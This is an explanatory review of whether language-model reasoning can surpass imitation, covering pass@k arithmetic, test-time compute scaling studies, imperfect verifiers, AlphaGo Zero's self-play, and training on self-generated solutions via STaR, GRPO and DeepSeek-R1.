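# Test-time compute, synthetic data and whether AI reasoning can go beyond imitation

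## What is claimed, and what "beyond imitation" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues a prompt roughly as its sources might have, and it has learned a good deal of grammar, fact, mathematics and programming. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model in the same way on a smaller set of chosen example answers, which it learns to reproduce token by token. Both stages are imitation in the plainest sense, because the target is always a text that already exists.

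In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes a complete attempt at a problem (a rollout), a verifier judges the result, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The verifier can be an answer key, a set of unit tests for a program, a proof checker or another model. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) limits RLVR to deterministic checks, with no learned reward model or AI judge, so that a person can audit the reward line by line. Under either definition, RLVR requires a way to tell correct results from incorrect ones, but no worked solutions from people.

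A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain uses more test-time compute, the computation done when answering a question rather than during training. Sampling many attempts and choosing among them also uses more. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or program instead of a person, and distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Distillation is still imitation, and it can copy a model's style without its ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested openly available models that had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, but targeted tests showed that fine-tuning had closed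 little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily.

One measure comes up constantly in this dispute. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

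pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, this comes to about 87%. The formula applies to each problem separately, so two models with the same average pass@1 can differ widely at pass@100. A model with a 2% chance on every problem will solve about 87% of them in a hundred tries, while a model with a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest will never solve more than 50%, however many tries it gets. Pass@k also counts a success even when nobody could have picked the right attempt out of the hundred. It measures what a model can produce, and getting usable answers from those attempts requires a verifier.

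### How the dispute arose

The underlying worry was that training text would run out. The podcaster Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presented the argument as a debate between a fictional believer and sceptic. The sceptic expected high-quality language data to run out within a year, and estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than existed. Synthetic data was the obvious solution, but even the believer admitted that there was no public evidence yet that it worked at scale.

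In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model whose accuracy rose with the computation it spent on an answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 along with an account of its training, which rewarded correct final answers. The argument then shifted from whether the data would run out toward what the new training does to a model. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that progress from human data alone was slowing and that AI systems would have to learn from experience, meaning data they generate by acting and observing the consequences. David Silver led the work on Go described below, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Their essay is hard to place in either camp because it is pessimistic about imitation but very optimistic about what can follow it. The debate was still going in June 2026, when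 Sutton argued on social media that a model trained to imitate human text recombines what people already know and is unlikely to produce new science that way.

### The optimistic argument

The argument that AI reasoning can go beyond imitation is that a model gives better answers when it thinks for longer, and a verifier can select the correct ones for training. Training on them produces a better model, which needs less thinking to do as well as the previous one. The new model then thinks for longer about harder problems, and the process repeats.

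The essayist Gwern gave a short version of the argument in January 2025, in a comment on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He wrote that every problem o1 solves becomes a training example for o3, OpenAI's next model. If o1 finds the answer after many wrong attempts, the developer can cut those attempts and train the next model on the clean transcript. On this view, an expensive reasoning model is mainly useful for producing its successor's training data, and selling access to it is secondary. Patel's believer had put rough numbers on the same idea a year earlier. In the believer's example, once a model completes a 500-line programming task one time in a hundred, training can reward those successes. The success rate rises to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and by then the model occasionally completes a 1,000-line task.

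Any of these links could fail. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think longer, and that this changed when developers applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning itself. Verifiers are readily available for some tasks and almost nonexistent for others. Software can check a formal proof automatically, but judging whether each cut in an edited video meets a professional standard takes slow and expensive human feedback. Patel's sceptic conceded that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, but denied that anyone had shown it adding to them. Gwern doubted that the loop would keep repeating. Until there was evidence of real transfer to distant tasks, he wrote, o1-style training might turn out to be "one weird trick" that lifts benchmark scores once. He also thought that search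 at answer time gives quick gains that soon level off, so the loop can continue only if the model itself improves each time round.

Even on the optimistic view, imitation plays a part, because a model that never succeeds never earns a reward to learn from. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the language model researcher Jason Wei describes the usual practice as using imitation to get the success rate above zero, then training the model only on its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

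### The precedent of Go

Supporters point to the game Go, where a loop of this kind has already produced a program much stronger than the best human players. The *Eric Jang* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast calls AlphaGo "the cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, first learned from human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then had it play earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The resulting network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of games. Another network learned from self-play to estimate who was winning, and AlphaGo combined these parts with Monte Carlo tree search,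 which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

One result from that work complicates the idea that self-play simply replaces imitation. The imitative network guided the search better than the self-play network did, even though the self-play network was stronger. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

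AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights. For any position the network outputs move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations turns **p** into better probabilities **π**, the program picks its move from **π**, and play goes on until the game ends with a result z of +1 or −1. Training then reduces the loss

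l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls its immediate choice of move towards what the search found, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The improved network makes the next search stronger. This method has every part of the optimistic chain. Search is the extra thinking, the game's result is the verifier, and the program's own games are the synthetic data.

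After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The most direct comparison with imitation is with a second network of the same architecture, which the researchers trained to predict human expert moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A larger training run later produced a version that won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human data. That score is weaker evidence because Master also relied on handcrafted features, so the human games were not the only difference.

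*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, again starting from random play and the rules. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It lost none of the 100 games in their match.

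Go has features that most tasks lack. The rules are exact, so a program can simulate the consequences of any move perfectly and as often as needed, and every game ends with a clear winner. Even so, the researchers had to choose the scoring rule with some care. They trained with one that a computer can apply to any final board, because the usual human rules give no definite score when play stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Self-play also supplies an opponent of matching strength at every stage, which has no equivalent in a task like designing a bridge. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never made the leap from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Mathematics and programming lie somewhere between, and Epoch AI expected reasoning models to do best on tasks like these, where pretraining supplies plenty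 of relevant knowledge and answers are easy to check.

A language model is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. A game of Go played with random moves still produces a winner, but random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof, so a language model has to start from human text. AlphaGo shows that starting from human data does not by itself limit a system to human-level performance, at least in a game where the winner can be determined with certainty.

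### Three versions of the barrier

"Imitation barrier" is an informal term that covers at least three claims in arguments about AI reasoning, and evidence against one may not refute the others. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) has a similar phrase in its title but concerns a different, statistical problem that arises when learners' models cannot exactly represent the process that generated their data.

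The performance ceiling is the claim that a model cannot do a task better than the people it learned from. The AlphaGo Zero paper makes a mild version of this claim, that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that copy experts. To refute it, someone would have to train a model only to imitate people of known skill and show that it outscores the best of them on an objective measure. The comparison must be with the best because beating the average contributor is much easier. If a model surpasses its teachers only after reinforcement learning, imitation may still have a ceiling, which reinforcement learning allowed the model to exceed. Silver and Sutton add that the verifier can also impose a ceiling, because a system rewarded by a human rater cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate.

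The sampling limit is the claim that training on a model's own attempts cannot reach solutions that the base model would almost never produce. Patel's sceptic held an early form of it. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows a thousand attempts at it, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1%, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. The believer replies that training on easier problems first may raise the model's odds of solving the hard one.

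Refuting the sampling limit would require problems that the trained model solves regularly but the base model fails in far more attempts than the training run made. If the base model catches up when given enough attempts, the limit has not been refuted. But no finite test can show that the base model's success rate is zero. A thousand straight failures are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and a large training run could find and amplify successes that rare. Anyone who claims to have broken the limit therefore has to report how many attempts the base model got.

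A model can pass the performance ceiling without passing the sampling limit. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate from 2% to 90% on contest problems that most experts fail. The model now outperforms those experts, but the base model may have been able to produce all of the same solutions given enough samples.

The concept limit is the claim that a model can recombine human concepts but cannot develop new bodies of concepts. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which compares language models with children, comes close to this claim by treating the models as "imitation engines". The concept limit is the hardest of the three claims to test, because human innovation also reuses old parts and there is no agreed measure of where recombination stops. Solving an open problem would not be enough to refute it if the proof only combined known techniques. Stronger evidence would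 be a concept that specialists cannot find in the earlier literature and then use to prove further results of their own. AlphaGo Zero provides a small example in Go. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favour previously unknown variations.

An example from Silver and Sutton suggests a cleaner test. They write that a system that learned only from the human thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and that getting beyond those terms took experiments on the world. A model trained only on text written before a body of ideas existed would refute the concept limit if it worked out those ideas without hints and then built on them.

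## What more computation at answer time buys

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that a model gives better answers when it thinks for longer. This is the easiest part of the argument to test, because an experimenter can keep a trained model's weights fixed, vary the computation used for each answer, and plot accuracy against computation. The shape of the curve depends heavily on the task and on what the model does with the extra tokens.

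### Three ways to spend it

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes everything a model could write in response to a prompt as a tree. Each token is a fork, and each complete answer is a leaf at the end of one path. Extra computation can lengthen a single path, produce more complete paths to choose among, or help decide which unfinished paths to continue.

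*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, the simplest way to lengthen a single line of reasoning. A reasoning model normally produces a special token when it has finished thinking. Budget forcing blocks this token and inserts a short text such as "Wait", so the model continues and may reconsider what it wrote. This is easy to set up, but all the computation goes into one line of reasoning, so a model that misreads the question early on will recover only if it notices the mistake itself.

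In repeated sampling, the model writes N complete answers, each from scratch, and a rule picks one. When the final answers are short enough to compare, the rule can be a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. If a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and its errors scatter over dozens of different wrong answers, the correct one will almost always win a large enough vote. But if one wrong answer accounts for 40% of attempts, that answer wins, and more attempts make this outcome more certain. A reliable verifier makes the vote unnecessary because it can identify a single correct answer among hundreds of attempts. Where no automatic check exists, another model can score the attempts, and the rule picks the one with the highest score.

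In search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates each partial solution, and the program drops the poor ones and extends the promising ones until some are complete. AlphaGo's tree search used the same idea. An unfinished proof is harder to judge than a complete one, and if the scorer underrates the right path early on, the search may abandon it for good. Many systems combine these methods, for example by searching first and then voting among the completed answers.

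### The early curves

OpenAI announced o1 with a chart of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, against test-time compute on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line. In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimated from the chart that accuracy rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as computation grew a hundredfold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The second 30 points therefore required ten times as much extra computation as the first 30. Ord found similar slopes for several other models and tests. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the straight line is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

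Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that a smaller model could match or beat a larger one through repeated sampling, which gives the model many attempts at each problem. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that adapting the amount of computation to the difficulty of each question helps. On problems that it already solved some of the time, a smaller model with a good allocation could match a much larger one. This condition matters for the sampling limit because it suggests that extra attempts help most where the model already has a reasonable chance.

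The mathematics of repeated sampling shows why the returns slow down. On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. A benchmark contains problems of very different difficulty, though, and Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, model the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The expected score is then

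pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function and the numbers a and b describe the spread. In the simplest case, a = b = 1, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally common and the formula reduces to k/(k + 1). One attempt solves 50% of the problems, ten attempts solve 91% and a hundred solve 99%. If every problem instead had a success rate of exactly 50%, ten attempts would already solve 99.9%. The easy problems fall quickly, and what remains are problems that the model almost never solves. When a benchmark has many of those, a is small and the failures shrink more slowly still, roughly in proportion to k^(−a).

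Roberts and colleagues used this model to ask how developers should train a network that will get many attempts. Producing a token takes about 2N operations for a network with N parameters (its adjustable weights), so the same amount of computation allows twice as many attempts from a network half the size. They fitted their formulas to 106 networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters and found that the best choice was a much smaller network than usual, trained on far more text than the standard 20 tokens per parameter. Networks they then trained this way outperformed conventional ones. But all of these networks were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were simple. The scores also use pass@k, so the advice holds only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

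### Much larger budgets

The most systematic recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each attempt had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the transcript became too long for the model to read, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The model could revise and resubmit its answers, but in only half the runs was it told whether each submission was correct.

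The table gives the average gain over the budget that evaluators typically allow. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in the budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
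| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. Their gain in points was small, but the budget had grown by little more than a third. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and using 600 times as many added almost nothing. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones, most of which were still gaining at larger budgets.

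The researchers suggest that the difference depends on whether a task gives the model something useful to do with the extra tokens. A model can use them to test a program, check a calculation or try another approach to a proof, but if it does not know the right dose of a drug, it probably cannot work it out by thinking for longer. They also warn that a different set-up might have produced gains where theirs did not.

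The reported gains look more usable than they are. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even in runs where the model had no way to identify the correct one. When they scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then revised it into a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling the model whether an answer was right nearly doubled the gain from the larger budget, from 8.3 to 15.5 points, but someone with an open question cannot supply that feedback. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because it rests on only twelve problems, and the variation around the average gain was almost as large as the gain.

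McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. At the largest budgets, using ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, again counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the ten short attempts did not overtake the single long one until the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens. For three of the newer models, the single long attempt still did better at the cap. A hard mathematical problem may need a minimum length of work within one attempt, which the short attempts don't reach.

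### Choosing the right attempt

Outside a benchmark, somebody has to decide which attempt to use, and an imperfect verifier limits how much repeated sampling can help. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at some problem are right. The verifier accepts every correct attempt, but also lets through 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are right and pass. Of the 9,800 wrong attempts, 98 pass too. So 98 of the 298 accepted answers, about a third, are wrong. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, then

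share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer passes, and after a hundred the chance is about 95%. But an answer that passes is still right only 67% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Accepted answers are much less reliable on harder problems. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, the same verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every correct one. For accepted answers to be 99% reliable at a 2% success rate, the verifier could accept only about one in 5,000 wrong attempts.

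*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this its main objection to using a weak model many times instead of a strong model once. Its test case is programming, where unit tests often miss errors. In the example above, resampling can never raise the weak model's accuracy above 67%, so a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead however many attempts the weak model gets. This assumes that the user picks at random among the accepted answers. A vote can do better if the accepted answers can be compared and the wrong ones disagree with each other, which works for numerical answers but rarely for programs or proofs. A formal proof checker avoids the problem because it accepts practically no invalid proofs.

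A learned scorer can be worse than a fixed check. If the system always picks the highest-scoring attempt, more attempts make it more likely that the scorer will overrate a wrong one. Hariri and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters. They gave five inexpensive models 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and computer use, and counted every call toward the budget, including calls that judged answers. They treated final accuracy as the chance that at least one attempt is correct multiplied by the chance that the system then picks a correct one.

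The programming results show how much accuracy the second step can lose. Each of the five models wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, which makes 500 cases. When the same model read its three programs and chose the best, 376 of the final submissions were correct, fewer than the 419 that the models got right with one attempt per problem. Much of the loss occurred because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Running the programs on the worked examples published with each problem, and keeping the one that passed the most, gave 453 and took less computation than asking a model to judge. In mathematics, where no such examples existed, judging with a fallback and simple voting performed almost equally well, with 186 and 182 correct out of 292.

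Self-revision can also lose correct answers. If a model is right with probability p at first, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, then its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

A model that starts at 80% accuracy, fixes 20% of its errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers ends up four points worse. The more accurate a model already is, the more correct answers it can spoil and the fewer errors it can fix. In the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 48.7% of a set of office-type workflows when it worked without stopping for review, and 34.4% when it reviewed its work every two steps. It could not undo its actions in those tasks, so bad advice from its own review could do lasting damage.

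Extra attempts also did not reliably make a cheaper model better value than a stronger one. On the mathematics problems, three attempts and a judging step raised Flash from 76.7% to 86.7%, at about 18 cents a problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model used for comparison, scored 95% with one attempt at about 10 cents. But on programming, Flash beat Opus with a single attempt at half the price. The samples are small (ten percentage points in mathematics is six problems) and the researchers ran each case once, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the general finding that more computation can lower accuracy.

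### How much of the gain comes from training

Reasoning models differ from their predecessors in that reinforcement learning has changed their weights and they write much longer answers. The optimistic argument depends on the change to their weights.

In 2025, Epoch AI tried to express the whole gain as an amount of pretraining. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their benchmark scores, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about nine times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 probably started from. Yet the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

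Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without an extended chain of thought, to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer answers. It treated Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the same model before reasoning training. The improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further improvement with extended thinking measures the effect of length. The two contributed about equally. But even without extended thinking, 3.7 produced two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so part of the gain credited to training also came from longer answers. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. They rest on few models, on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was trained from, and on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the training data.

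Ord puts the share of training lower. The second panel of the o1 chart shows accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in that compute took accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, a slope roughly half as steep as for test-time compute. At half the slope, the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases, so matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute would take 10,000 times more training compute. Ord checked this against OpenAI's chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning accompanied a rise from about 26% to 88%. On his account, the first reasoning models improved somewhat at a fixed answer length, but they benefited more from learning to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the preprint version of the essay, Ord concludes that most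 future gains of this kind will require longer and longer reasoning, which will make every answer cost more.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes depend on a few points. The slope also varies with the training algorithm. In one much smaller academic comparison, one method improved more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to make o1's training efficient while it was still a small part of the total cost.

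A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's essay made a more basic objection, that comparing slopes makes sense only while both curves are still rising, and a model's test-time curve eventually levels off. Reinforcement learning may raise the level at which this happens, in which case no amount of extra thinking would bring the earlier model up to the later one. The commenter asked whether the purely pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 would match the finished product if it could think for a hundred times as long. Ord agreed that training enables longer reasoning, and said he thought most of its benefit came from that.

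That reply makes the disagreement much smaller. The gains from training and from longer answers can't simply be added together, because the extra tokens became valuable only after training. Any percentage split therefore depends on which change the analyst makes first. Ord's argument establishes fairly well that the benefits of reinforcement learning have mostly arrived together with longer answers, but not that longer answers alone could have produced them.

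The same discussion also covered why the training curve is shallower. Ord had suggested that right-or-wrong rewards carry very little information. A second commenter replied that a constant inefficiency shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, and suggested several things that could change the slope, including rollouts getting longer during training. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation and estimated the effect. In DeepSeek-R1's training, rollout length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope. The problem would then be partly fixable, since developers can try to limit rollout length.

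### Reach, price and novelty

A higher average score can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the old ones more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separated the two by counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four.

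The price of a given level of performance has still fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December 2025. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. How much poor returns matter also depends on what the answer is worth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord on LessWrong, notes that logarithmic returns would be much less of a problem if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Most everyday uses have no spending threshold above which the answer becomes so much more valuable.

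These curves can't show whether a solution is new. Benchmark problems have known answers, and grading usually checks only the final answer, so a correct solution raises the score by the same amount whether the model reproduced a standard method, combined two familiar ones or invented something.

The curves also leave the question of the sampling limit open. If independent attempts from a fixed model eventually include a correct solution, the model could already produce that solution, and the curve shows how rare it was. Very long attempts are harder to interpret, because a model that runs programs and reads the results gains information that was not in its weights or the prompt. Epoch AI writes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute, but it does not report giving the earlier models enough compute to check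 this.

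## How models are trained on their own solutions, and what that has achieved

Extra computation at answer time helps only with the question being answered. To make the gain last, developers have to train the model on its successful attempts. Researchers had a working method for this more than two years before o1.

### The loop in its early form

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents the loop as a short algorithm. It needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that show the model how to reason before answering.

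1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. The program discards each attempt whose final answer is wrong.
3. The developers fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model returns to step 1, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Nobody checks the reasoning itself, so the method assumes that reasoning which ends in a correct answer is usually better than reasoning which doesn't. Training this way is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because attempts with zero reward do not contribute to the update.

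The researchers used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. With STaR, it scored 68.8%.

A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so the model stops improving once it solves no new ones. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was 30 times larger. Hints helped much less on grade-school word problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to only 10.7% and the model found usable solutions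 to fewer than 29% of the training problems.

The addition experiment is more relevant to the sampling limit. At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints it improved in stages, generally doing badly on sums of n digits until it did well on sums of n − 1. This is a small example of the progression that Patel's believer predicted. In a run that added longer sums to the training set, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on. But people had supplied the digit-by-digit method in the prompt's worked examples, and GPT-J learned to apply it reliably and to longer sums.

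STaR also had trouble with correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Random guessing gets a fifth of five-option questions right, and the filter keeps those attempts too. When the researchers made sampling more random to collect more solutions, they got more lucky answers and a worse model. The starting model also has to be good enough. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not improve by training on its own solutions, even on arithmetic.

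### Learning from the wrong attempts as well

STaR discards its failures, but a failed attempt also carries information if the model solved the same problem another time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses both. The model makes a group of attempts at one question, the verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

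Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, then

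advantage of a correct attempt = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a wrong attempt = −√(p/(1 − p))

Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. A correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but only +0.38 if seven of the eight are correct.

If the eight attempts are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that filters out such groups. The pass@k formula, with k equal to the group size, gives the chance that a group contains at least one correct attempt. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing a correct attempt in a group of 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%.

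The full objective also limits how far each update can go. For each question, the algorithm maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely in one update does not increase the objective further. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. The earlier standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

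The first results were useful but modest. *DeepSeekMath* started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, and GRPO raised its score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Researchers still use GRPO as a baseline. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) added a signal to it based on agreement among rollouts and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average pass@1 in mathematics was 6.0 points higher than with plain GRPO (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6). Pass@4 was only 2.1 points higher, so much of the improvement was probably in consistency.

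### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented large run. DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would restrict what the model tried. They prompted the model only to put its reasoning in a marked section and then give an answer. The reward gave equal weight to correctness, meaning a correct answer or a program that passed its tests, and to following the format.

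Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The chains of thought grew steadily longer and contained more checking and changes of approach, although the researchers did not specifically reward either. Accuracy jumped around step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, so the earlier limit had probably been reducing accuracy.

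Each step of R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. But the run went through the question set only 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 attempts on average. If the base model writes a particular solution once in a thousand attempts, the chance of that solution appearing in 26 of its attempts is less than 3%. R1-Zero must therefore have learned mostly from questions it could already solve fairly often, and any progress on the hardest questions depended on transfer from the others. Pass@1 scores can't show whether this transfer produced new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

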